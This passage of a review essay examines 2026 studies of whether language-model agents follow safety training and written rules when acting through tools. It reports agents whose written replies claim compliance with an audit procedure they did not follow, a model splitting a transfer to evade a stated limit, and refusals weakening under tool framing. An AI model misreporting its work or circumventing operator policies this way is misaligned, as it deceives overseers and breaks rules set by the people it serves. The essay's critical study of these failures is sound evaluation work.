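Safety reminders reduced divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. Each percentage is based on at most 128 requests, so small differences mean little. The chat runs used the same system prompt, so the reminders may also have changed which requests a model refused in chat. But any additional refusals would probably be of borderline requests, which seem more likely than others to be carried out with tools. That would raise divergence, so the extra refusals probably don't explain the drop.

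*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares direct and tool versions of harmful requests in 1,040 matched pairs. GPT-OSS-20B refused 85.2% of the direct requests and 45.0% of the tool versions. The refusal rate fell from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in *Behavior Beyond Text*, the two versions of each request are worded differently. Other models judged nearly all the pairs to be equivalent in meaning, which supports the comparison, but a model can still be more likely to refuse one of two sentences that mean the same thing.

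### Refusals written before the tool responds

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, each with one tool, which fetched a web page. The user gave an address and asked for help with something harmful based on the page. In 33.6% of the cases in which a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. The models wrote these refusals before they could have read the page, so a change of mind after reading it cannot explain them.

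These calls are less serious than leaking a patient record, however, because fetching a public page harms nobody. A model could also reasonably refuse the harmful task and still open the page to see whether it can help in another way, but that explanation doesn't fit most of the calls. On average across the models, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call were harmful, or 59.5% by a stricter standard. Nawal and colleagues do not report this figure separately for calls that came with a refusal.

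The experiment also shows that a request's harmfulness affects whether models call a tool. The seven models called the tool for 95–100% of requests to summarize the same page, but for 8–90% of the harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of three commercial models that Nawal and colleagues added, called it for 94.6% of the summary requests but only 21.3% of the harmful ones.

One model, Mistral 7B, gave harmful responses more often in text than through tool calls. It called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall. Counting only forbidden calls would make it look like the safest of the seven models.

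Nawal and colleagues then added a safety warning to the system prompt and an instruction not to make unsafe calls to the tool's description. In the six models with complete runs, the average calling rate on harmful requests fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. The change ranged from a drop of 35.8 points in Hermes 3, a variant of Llama 3.1 8B, to a rise of 2.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B. These additions had less effect than the GAP benchmark's instruction, and the models were much smaller, but the average again moved in the intended direction.

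### Tools or wording

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* avoids one weakness of the matched pairs by keeping the harmful request unchanged. Its eight open-weight models refused 73–100% of the requests in chat, but 10–79% when they were given tools and instructed to call them. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B's fell only from 94% to 78%. Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt, without providing tools, had no consistent effect.

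When models saw the tools but were told to answer in prose, the researchers counted a call to the relevant harmful function as compliance, so the lost refusals appear to be calls that models made despite the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 55% of the time in the version of this condition where the system prompt contained no competing request for tool calls, so the instruction to answer in prose seems to have failed in a large share of its runs.

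The size of the drop depends on the setup. GPT-OSS-20B appears both here and in *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, and its refusal rate fell by 20 points in one and by 40 in the other.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) varied tool access and prompt wording independently in models that process both images and text. The researchers paired images with harmful questions and gave the models tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. In five commercial models, access to tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 percentage points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a more structured one. Changing the prompt structure alone added at most half a point.

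The content of the tool results had little effect on refusals. Models failed to refuse about 34% of the time both with a working zoom tool and with one that secretly returned the original image. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request loses influence as tool results pile up after it. If so, an operator's rule could lose influence in the same way, but they did not test operator rules.

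This study scores the final text, and its tools do nothing harmful, so tool use weakened refusals in written answers too. This result fits poorly with the idea that models behave well in text and badly in actions. It suggests that working with tools makes models somewhat more compliant in general, which could also explain some of the divergence between text and actions in other experiments.

Where a request falls in a session also matters, and most tests put the harmful request first. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tool tasks, with no safety content, before a harmful request arrived. After 20 tasks, the models handled the harmful request safely 9 to 52 percentage points more often than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, and the largest Gemma 4 model tested rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.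 Tests that open with the harmful request may therefore overstate how often an agent already at work would carry it out.

### A written limit on transfers

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran the experiment closest to the shop's refund rule. They gave two models a bank's policy that no single transfer may exceed $1,000 and that nobody may split a payment to get around the limit. This policy came from the prompt, whereas a refusal to leak medical records comes from training. The models received the same requests with and without a transfer tool. In the text-only runs, a reply counted as a violation if its advice went against the policy.

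| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, text | Llama 3.1 70B, tool | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims administrator authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount exceeded the limit. With the tool, it announced two separate transactions and made two transfers of $1,000 each, which the policy expressly forbids.

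The results for these two models support the weak claim, that written instructions control actions less than they control text. In eight of the ten comparisons, the model broke the policy more often with the tool. But the abstract is wrong to say that both models complied perfectly in text, because Mistral did not, and in emergencies Mistral broke the policy equally often with and without the tool. The text condition was also easier, because a model without a transfer tool cannot send the money whatever the policy is, and so gives up nothing by refusing. There were also no runs without the limit.

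Yu and colleagues also report that, on the requests with arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases but completed one in only 41%, and they attribute the difference to blocking. But the 41% comes from the setting in which the software blocked nothing, so every attempt there should have succeeded. It is exactly half of 82%, which is what they would get if they divided the completed violations by all 100 runs with tools, even though only 50 of those runs allowed violations to go through. The gap may therefore result from the choice of denominator.

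### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small, and newer versions have replaced most of the large ones. No one appears to have published a rerun of the GAP benchmark or of *Behavior Beyond Text* on the leading models of late 2026. The available evidence comes from tests that differ in important ways.

Access to tools had small effects on the newest large models that Takehi and colleagues tested. It raised failed refusals by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, the most affected of the eleven models. The increase for Claude Opus 4.6 was 4.5 points, so there is no sign that the effect disappeared between Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

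*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Luna that suggest refusal rates shouldn't be used as a measure of safety. Alone, the model explicitly refused 46.0% of directly worded harmful requests. Inside an agent called DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. An agent can fail to do harm without refusing, for example by giving a useless answer. DrugAgent doesn't always make harmful requests less successful, since in another comparison it raised their success rate by 70 percentage points.

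Developers now test agents on harmful requests separately from chat. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refuses more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt further improved the handling of harmful requests. Neither result compares how a model handles the same request in text and in tool calls.

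## Rules for argument values, and the effect of the output format

Formatting rules test more directly than harmful requests whether a model follows written instructions. Developers don't train models to avoid commas in a refund note, so a model that reliably avoids them must be following the prompt. A short program can check the result. However, these rules apply only once the model has decided to make the tool call.

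### Format rules in the schema

*Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) presents IFEval-FC, a benchmark of 750 cases. Each case consists of one function, a format rule in the description of one parameter, and a user's request that the function can meet. The rule might set the number of words or forbid punctuation. GPT-5 wrote five requests per function without seeing the rule, so the tested model has to reshape the user's words to follow it. A program then checks the argument. For example, if the shop's schema described a `note` parameter as "Reason for the refund, without commas" and a customer wrote "The coat arrived torn, damp and two weeks late", the model would have to rewrite the sentence.

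Skripko tested twelve configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Russian GigaChat series, and none scored above 80%. Averaging the published scores by rule gives 22% for GigaChat 2, 51% for GPT-4o, 78% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and just under 80% for o4-mini. Individual rules varied far more:

| Rule for the argument | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | o4-mini, low reasoning |
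|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title in special markers | 76% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Number of words | 72% | 96% | 82% | 78% |
| Number of commas | 28% | 78% | 56% | 82% |
| How often a letter appears | 28% | 54% | 36% | 86% |
| Value in quotation marks | 18% | 62% | 88% | 56% |
| Number of all-capital words | 64% | 14% | 76% | 90% |
| Spacing pattern | 76% | 24% | 88% | 98% |
| Value is valid JSON | 40% | 68% | 58% | 0% |

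Every score is a multiple of 2%, which implies 50 cases per rule. With five requests per function, each rule covers about ten functions, so one confusing function can change a score by ten percentage points.

Some of the low scores are unsurprising, because language models process text as tokens and so find it hard to count letters in any format. Other scores are odd. The 0% for o4-mini is hard to explain as lack of ability, since the model has to write valid JSON to make the call at all. All three GigaChat models also scored 0% on this rule. Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on all-capital words than Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model that scored 78%. Perhaps the checker expected a string and o4-mini supplied a JSON object, or perhaps Opus understood an ambiguous rule differently. Skripko doesn't explain these scores, which may reflect how the checker works more than what the models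 can do.

The 80% ceiling also depends on how Skripko selected the cases. He dropped rules that models found easy, such as writing everything in lowercase, where they often scored 90–100%. He also dropped tasks where models easily got all five requests right. The benchmark therefore ranks models on hard rules but doesn't estimate how often they would follow a typical one. Skripko also used the system prompt to tell the model, in capitals, to call a function "no matter what" and never ask for clarification, because recent Claude models often asked the user a question instead of making the call.

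These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on IFEval, the benchmark for text replies from which Skripko adapted many of the rules. Leading models now score nearly perfectly on IFEval, according to *ComplexIF* (2026), but it has a different mix of rules, still includes its easy cases, and has models write their own text instead of reworking a user's. *ComplexIF* also tested 14 models and found that they still fail many harder instructions in text. Skripko didn't test the same rules in text replies or run a condition without the rules, so his scores can't be used to test the weak claim.

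There appear to be no scores for 2026 models. In 2025 the newer models did much better than their predecessors, so current models would probably score higher.

### A search that should return nine results

Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) concerns an even simpler rule, which fixed one argument at one number. The developers wanted to measure how a search tool's performance changed with the number of documents it returned, which the agent set through a parameter usually called `top_k`. In one test, they told GPT-4o-mini in the prompt that it "MUST" use a given format for its search calls, with this value set to 9. The model complied in 68.4% of 1,135 calls.

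The developers didn't run the agent without the instruction. But 9 is an unusual number of results to request, so a model would probably rarely choose it without the instruction. If so, the instruction had a large effect on the argument, even though the agent didn't follow it in almost a third of calls.

The developers then changed the prompt to instruct the model to send the code word `dinosaur` instead of the number. The search service translated this into nine results and other search settings. Adherence rose to 100%, again over 1,135 calls, and stayed there through dozens of later experiments.

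Microsoft suggests that models adjust the value to what they expect to be a helpful number of results, but have no reason to change a meaningless word. This is plausible, but the fix also changed the parameter's name and replaced a number with a word. The developers never tried a code such as "top-k=9", which would have kept the word format and restored the meaning. It would also help to know which wrong values the model sent, because nearly always sending 5 or 10 could be a habit from training, while asking for more documents when the question was broad would support Microsoft's explanation. The developers saw the same kind of problem in models up to GPT-5-mini but give no figures for the others.

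A code word works only for a value that the operator knows in advance. The shop could use one for a refund's currency but not for its amount, which the model has to work out for each order. For production software, Microsoft recommends setting values known in advance on the server and not showing them to the agent.

### Accuracy and adherence

A common explanation for failures in tool calls is format interference, the idea that writing strict syntax uses up capacity the model needs for the content. But most of the evidence for it concerns whether the model does the task correctly, not whether it follows a separate rule.

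A call can be accurate without following the rules, and vice versa. Suppose the shop wants refund notes in lowercase. A call with the right order, the right amount and the note "Torn Coat" is accurate but breaks the rule. If the note is "torn coat" but the order number is wrong, the call follows the rule but is inaccurate. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) draws a related distinction between what a model loses by keeping to a format and how models fail to keep to it. For programming tasks, *CIFE* (2025) scores code's correctness separately from its adherence to developers' requirements. Across 14 models, adherence tended to fall as the number of instructions grew.

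In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy rather than instruction following, despite the title. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right values. In the native condition, models used the special call syntax they had learned in training. In the prompted condition, the tool definitions were ordinary instructions and the call was an ordinary reply. The researchers' own method also uses prompted calls, but a separate small model makes them and is not given the main model's replies. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for requests from real users and the second is for constructed requests.

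| Model | Native | Prompted | Prompted, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 62.5% / 41.9% | 44.3% / 77.4% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 53.0% / 71.8% | 53.2% / 72.8% | 57.7% / 76.5% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 74.6% / 83.0% | 73.6% / 65.3% | 72.8% / 84.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 81.5% / 88.6% | 82.8% / 88.7% | 86.7% / 94.1% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 75.5% / 88.8% | 78.3% / 89.7% | 83.3% / 94.9% |

The first two columns give the cleaner comparison. For the Qwen models, seven of the eight differences between these columns are under three points. In the eighth, the 1.7B model scored almost 18 points lower with prompting than with native calls. Only Phi-4 Mini gained much from prompting, and its native scores are so low that it may barely support native calls.

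The separate model produced most of the improvement for Qwen. Taheri and colleagues write that their method consistently beats both alternatives, but their table shows that on real users' requests, Phi-4 Mini did better with plain prompting and Qwen-3 1.7B did slightly better with native calls. They credit part of the gain to hiding the main model's replies. But the test categories consist of single requests, so there is little earlier conversation to hide, and other differences in the prompts may matter more.

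### Choosing tools in prose

In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, prose was more accurate than JSON calls by a much wider margin, 87.5% to 69.1%. The ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, played either a support agent for a music venue, with seven tools, or a mental health assistant, with eight. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected set of tools.

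In the JSON condition, the models received the tools through the API in the usual way. The alternative, called Natural Language Tools, has three steps. First, a model writes a short passage of thinking, then lists every tool with a YES or NO, such as "Talk to a Human – YES". Next, a program reads the list and runs the tools marked YES. Finally, a separate step, which may use another model, produces the response to the user.

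All ten models improved, but by very different amounts. Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while GPT-5 rose only from 86% to 92%. The average gain was 26.1 points for open-weight models and 10.6 for closed ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that closed models have had more training in structured calls. The experiment's 6,400 trials used only 32 different user messages, repeated across models, prompts and runs.

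The conditions differed in much more than syntax. The prose version instructed the model to think in writing first and to decide explicitly about every tool, and it made tool choice a separate step. Its input was also about half as long, at 563 tokens instead of 1,070. Johnson and colleagues propose five mechanisms for the gain, only one of which is the burden of strict syntax. They found that messages requiring several tools failed more often in the JSON condition, but this would also happen if models overlooked some of the tools. When another model reworded all the prompts, the advantage of prose fell from 21.2 points to 15.4.

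A better test of format interference, which Johnson and colleagues didn't run, would keep the thinking and the complete list of tools but have the model write its decisions as a JSON object, with true or false for each tool. If accuracy stayed near 87.5%, the syntax would not be the problem.

Their score comes closer to measuring adherence than most accuracy scores do, because tool descriptions are partly rules. In their example prompt, the tool for reaching a human is only for "explicit requests", so a model that uses it for every angry customer has broken a written condition. But the score also drops when a model misunderstands the customer. None of the tools took arguments, so the score provides no evidence about whether models follow rules for argument values.

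### Schemas that block the call

In some setups, the output format makes a tool call impossible. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that their deployed agent stopped using its tools when its final answer had to fit a JSON schema. They tested GPT-5.4-mini and six open-weight models: four Qwen models, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model had to analyse an inquiry from a lighting importer, with instructions in the prompt to search the web for the company's background.

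With tools but no schema, all seven models called a tool in every run. With a schema but no tools, they almost always produced valid output. With both, GPT-5.4-mini still called tools every time, but the open-weight models never did. Stronger instructions in the system prompt or user message did not help the affected models, nor did the API option that requires a call. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not restore the calls either.

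Li and colleagues found the cause in the serving software, which enforced the schema by constrained decoding from the first token. Qwen models start a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket. The grammar for the final answer did not allow that tag at any of the points they inspected, so the software could not sample the start of a search call, however strongly the model favoured one.

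Some models seem to have recognized that a search was needed, since their JSON sometimes included a field marking one as necessary. One of the Qwen models instead filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", which later software could mistake for real information. Li and colleagues hypothesize that models put satisfying the schema ahead of acting, but the missing calls don't require a psychological explanation. It would be a mistake to count them as disobedience, as it would be with forced calls.

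The main comparison used one prompt with five runs per condition. Zero calls in five runs would normally be compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 45%. But a mask that excludes the call makes calling impossible, and more than 200 further queries to one of the Qwen models also produced no calls. The same cause is likely for GPT-OSS and Nemotron but less well established, because Li and colleagues did not trace those models in the same way.

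Running the model twice solved the problem. In the first pass, it could call tools and didn't have to follow a schema. In the second, it had to fit the results to the schema without using tools. The calling rate returned to 100% and the output remained valid, but this took more time and tokens.

In *FlowMind*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure with JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular schema. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to complete a task with tools and record its steps as a reusable workflow. They tried four ways of organizing the agent, and all four failed with JSON mode, while three succeeded without it.

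This is weak evidence for format interference because it comes from one model on one test case. Without JSON mode, the agent also had extra chances to succeed, because software recovered calls from mixed text and sent corrective prompts when a call failed. Liu and colleagues think JSON mode suppressed the prose reasoning that a small model needs before it acts. The agent could also have failed because JSON mode blocked a tool-call tag, but they describe calls written as JSON within the text, so the agent may not have used such tags.

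Another result from Liu and colleagues is more relevant to adherence. When the agent handled the task and the workflow together, in 133 of 200 failures it did most of the task correctly but stopped without recording any workflow. Prompting it again at that point raised the pass rate from 4.3% to 15.1%. The agent could evidently make these calls in the required format at least some of the time, but it often failed to act on the original instruction after a long series of other actions.

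### Changing less at once

When a format leaves the model room to reason, the loss of accuracy can disappear. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested this on hard maths problems, with a function for submitting the answer. When the API forced GPT-4o-mini to call the function, it solved 10% of the problems, because it wrote only the arguments, without showing any working. When the call was optional, it solved 57% but used the function in only 8 of 100 runs. With the optional function, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and made the call in the same response in 70 of 100 runs. It scored 57%, compared with 56% when it reasoned and answered in plain text.

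Forced calls might similarly harm adherence to rules that require a calculation, such as a limit on the total refunded for one order. A rule against commas takes less reasoning to follow, so forced calls may affect it less. *Capacity, Not Format* measures only whether answers are correct, so it doesn't test either possibility.

Differences in prompts can also make the effect of format look larger than it is. *Mind the Gap: Diagnosing Constraint Discovery Failures in Text-in-Image Editing* (2026), which is unrelated to the GAP benchmark, compared prose and JSON answers. In its main experiment, where the task description also differed, prose scored 8.2 points higher. With matched prompts, the gap was 3.8 points across four models and 3,089 paired decisions. On a slightly different average, the penalty for JSON was 8.7 points for GPT-4o but only 1.0 for Claude. Markdown did about as well as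 free prose, so the lower scores seem to come from rigid JSON rather than from structure in general.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) comes closer to testing whether format weakens a rule. It measured how far an emotional story moved eight models' decisions when those decisions were supposed to depend on rules. The shift was −0.8% when the models answered in free text and −0.5% when they filled in a JSON schema, with 95% intervals of roughly 3.5 points either way. Format made no detectable difference, but the story hardly swayed the models in either format, so a difference would have been hard to find. Filling in a schema also differs from making a tool call that software executes.

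None of these experiments supports the claim that JSON alone causes a large, general loss of adherence to instructions. The largest losses occurred when the format prevented the model from reasoning first or from making the call at all.

### Actions written as code

If JSON syntax were the main obstacle, capable models should do better when they call their tools from a script, because code is a familiar format for them.

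*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested 14 models on 309 tasks from a newer version of the Berkeley leaderboard. On average, they were right 78.6% of the time with JSON calls and 77.0% with Python scripts. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, improved from 73.5% to 84.1%. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored between 20 and 27 points lower with scripts. Without those three, scripts have a modest advantage, averaging 82.3% against 78.0% for JSON.

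These figures don't measure adherence to formatting rules. The scorer converts values to lowercase and removes punctuation before comparing them, so it would accept "Torn Coat" even though the shop's rule requires lowercase.

The three weaker models did, however, break a written instruction that told every model to use real line breaks in its script instead of the two characters `\n`. As a result, any script they wrote that was longer than one line crashed. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller and older than GPT-5.4-mini, followed the same instruction. The researchers interpret the failure as a gap in ability. But the rule is confusing, because the script was an argument in a JSON call and JSON represents a line break inside a string as `\n`, so a model could understand the rule and still apply it at the wrong level.

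The format also affected how many actions fitted into one response. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tests with up to 70 calls, in 75% of tests with 72, and in none with 100. With a Python script it made all 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 even with JSON. An operator who told Sonnet to notify 100 customers at once using JSON might therefore see the instruction fail for a reason unrelated to its wording.

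Code can also help agents finish long tasks. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), running out of steps accounted for 25.76% of failures with JSON calls but only 0.02% with Python, because one script can do the work of many calls. Using an app that the task did not call for, an error closer to breaking a rule, made up a similar share of failures in both formats. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that stating in the tool descriptions what form of data each function returns changed success by up to 40 points for some code-writing agents, but not for others.

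The clearest evidence about adherence to instructions comes from *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), which compared coding agents that had their usual tools with agents that could only run code. The share of tasks solved differed by less than three percentage points. The researchers could switch off the unwanted tools in Claude Code, but OpenAI's Codex had no setting to disable its tool for patching files. So they told Codex in the prompt not to use that tool, and forbidden patch calls stayed below 1%.

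In this case, a written instruction alone kept the agent from calling one of its default tools. Yang and colleagues counted only registered calls to the tool, so they could have missed attempts to get around the ban by other means. The agent also gave up little by obeying, because it could edit the same files by running code.

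## Instructions about procedure, checked against the tool log

Yang and colleagues told Codex not to use its patching tool, which restricted the agent's method without specifying the result. Many workplace rules are like this. The shop wants its agent to look up an order before refunding it, and an auditor may want each document opened separately. The finished work often looks the same whether or not the agent followed the method, so checking such a rule usually requires the log of tool calls.

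### Fifty files

Shin's study, published in May 2026, tests such rules most directly. It also introduced the measure of verbal minus actual compliance. In its main task, a model has to check 50 files that contain planted errors. The model can open them one at a time with a reading tool or hand them all to a batch tool called `batch_verify`, but it is instructed to open each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. Shin scores the model's agreement from its text and its actual compliance from the log, as the share of files it opened individually.

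Shin ran six models ten times each with four versions of the prompt. The table shows the average share of files that the models opened individually.

| Model | Default | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
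| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

No model followed the method in any of the 60 default sessions, although in at least 90% of those sessions the model's text claimed that it had. The models also never followed it in 45 sessions that varied the randomness of their output, or in 45 more that used medical, legal and educational material.

The 0% adherence under the default prompt is hard to interpret because the paper describes that prompt only as "check these files". If the prompt contained nothing more, the models had no method to disobey, and the default runs are a baseline without the rule. Adding an explicit ban on batch reading then raised average adherence from 0% to about 66%. But if the prompt gave no method, it is hard to see what Claude agreed to in all ten sessions. If the default prompt did contain the full instruction, six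 models ignored it completely, and four of them obeyed almost completely when the prompt also banned batch reading.

On either reading, the wording of the prompt had a large effect on the tool calls, which contradicts the strong claim that prose has no effect on actions. All 30 default sessions that received a single correction partway through also complied afterward. But GPT-4o broke the explicit ban in all ten of its sessions, so the effect varies greatly between models.

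Oddly, the deadline raised average adherence to about 75%, more than the ban did, even though a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut. Models may treat any added emphasis as a sign that the request is serious, or the prompts may have differed in more than these short phrases.

In a separate experiment, adherence to the same instruction was 26% when it was in the tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated it in several places. A tool's description seems to be a poor place for a rule about how to do the whole task, though it may be a good place to explain when to use the tool, as Anthropic advises.

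### Removing the shortcut

Shin attributes the failures partly to the batch tool offering the same result for less work. To test this, he removed the tool. In three models, the share of files opened individually rose from 0% to an average of about 75%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reaching 100% and Llama 24%.

This is weak evidence that the models were following the instruction. Without the batch tool, opening files one at a time is the only way to check them, so a model that had never seen the instruction might do the same. A run with neither the batch tool nor the instruction would have settled the question. Shin suggests that Llama may have a built-in preference for delegating, but Llama still left about three quarters of the files unopened when it had no tool left to delegate to, so it may have stopped early.

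Other tasks in the study show more about how much the shortcut matters.

| Instruction | Average adherence | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually (default prompt) | 0% | 0% |
| Find private data, mask it, then analyse | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file, report findings, then go on to the next | 63% | 0–100% |
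| Record a rationale for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

The third and fourth tasks also let the model choose between batch and individual reading, and Claude followed both instructions in every session. The privacy task had no batch tool, yet the models skipped the masking step in 96% of sessions. Having a shortcut tool available probably matters for file reading, but it can't be the general explanation for why models break procedural instructions.

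The 0% and the 97% are also less comparable than they look. The file-reading figure comes from the default prompt, and the ban alone would have placed that task slightly above the fourth one. Recording a rationale mostly means writing more text, so a model can do it without giving up anything.

### Rewards that do not depend on actions

Shin's deeper explanation is the way models are trained. For many models, people compare written answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. His first theorem assumes a reward *R(y)* that depends only on the text *y*, and a user who cares about the actions *b*. If the same text can accompany different actions, two models can earn the same reward even though one serves the user better. According to the theorem, a model that maximizes this reward will, on average, promise to follow procedures more often than it follows them.

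The first half of this argument is sound. If the shop's agent writes "I've checked your order and refunded $180" and raters see only that sentence, the agent earns the same reward whether or not it looked up the order, so training gives it no reason to check.

The conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. A model that always promises to look up the order and always does so also earns the maximum reward, and its gap is zero. The proof excludes this model by assuming that, under every reward-maximizing policy, the actions still vary for a given text in ways that matter to the user. But a model that always promises and sometimes disobeys has a positive gap by definition, so the proof assumes most of what it is meant to show. Its last step also assumes that training favours promises and that the model favours shortcuts. Both are plausible, but neither is in the theorem's list of assumptions.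 The theorem supports a weaker statement, that such a reward is the same whether or not the model obeys.

The assumption about rewards may also be out of date for agents. It describes the classic method of training chatbots, and Shin presents no evidence about how developers computed rewards for the six models he tested. A reward for code that passes its tests depends on the files the agent edited, so it does depend on actions. But it can still be unaffected by procedure, because a working fix earns the same reward whether or not the agent reproduced the bug first. A version of the argument therefore still applies to agents rewarded only for results.

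Rewards can also depend on the procedure itself. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote procedural rules in a formal language, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", and had a program check them against the log. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

They made this score half of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and based the other half on the answer's correctness and the log's similarity to a reference. On kinds of procedure the model had not seen in training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and accuracy by 38. Shin accepts that his theorem doesn't apply to rewards of this kind. Neither study shows how common such rewards are at the leading developers.

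Shin's results across tasks fit his explanation, since models best followed the instructions that leave visible traces in the reply. But he didn't measure rewards, and effort explains much of the same pattern, since opening 50 files takes 50 calls, which is far more work than writing a rationale.

### What readers of the text could detect

Since the models usually claimed to have complied, Shin also tested whether people could detect the failures without the log. Nine people without special expertise read the text of 29 sessions and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. Shin excluded a tenth rater who knew about the tool calls. The nine raters agreed only slightly, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models had complied in 15 of the sessions, but by majority vote the raters recognized none of them.

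Zero out of 15 is worse than guessing, though Shin treats it as confirmation that the text contains no usable evidence. Someone choosing among the three labels at random would get about five right, and would get none right only about 0.2% of the time. More likely, the raters were all reluctant to call any session compliant. Without their results for the other 14 sessions, we can't tell whether they could distinguish the two groups.

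Six language models given the same task were right 40–53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, but always answering "compliant" would have been right in 15 of 29 cases, or 52%. The test is therefore too small and unbalanced to show whether the models extracted anything from the text. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

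The second theorem says that the problem cannot be solved by better readers. It rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *B* be what the model did, *Y* its text and *f(Y)* any judgement based on the text alone. Then

*I(B; f(Y))* ≤ *I(B; Y)*,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A reader can't learn more about the log than the text contains.

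This is an upper limit, and it may be high. Suppose that half of all replies mention a batch check, and that the model obeyed in 10% of the sessions with a mention and 90% of those without. A reader who goes by the mention will be right 90% of the time. The uncertainty about whether the model obeyed is 1 bit before reading and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the text contains 0.53 bits of information about whether it obeyed, and the inequality only rules out a reader extracting more.

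To get from this ceiling to zero, Shin looks at the residual, the part of the behaviour that remains after the best prediction from the text. He then assumes that the residual is statistically independent of the text. When the question is simply whether the model obeyed, this assumes the conclusion. Let *p* be the probability of obedience for a given text. The residual is 1 − *p* if the model obeyed and −*p* if it didn't, so its possible values depend on *p*. It can be independent of the text only if *p* is the same for every text, which means that the text reveals nothing about obedience. (The one exception is a text that reveals everything, which leaves no residual.)

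How much a reply reveals about the procedure therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between models, tasks and prompts. Keeping and checking the logs is good practice regardless, because an operator with the log doesn't need to infer the procedure from the reply.

### Newer tests of procedure

Shin is the study's only author, and the models he tested date from 2024 and 2025. No one appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique. However, several later studies have used logs to check whether agents, mostly coding agents, followed procedural instructions.

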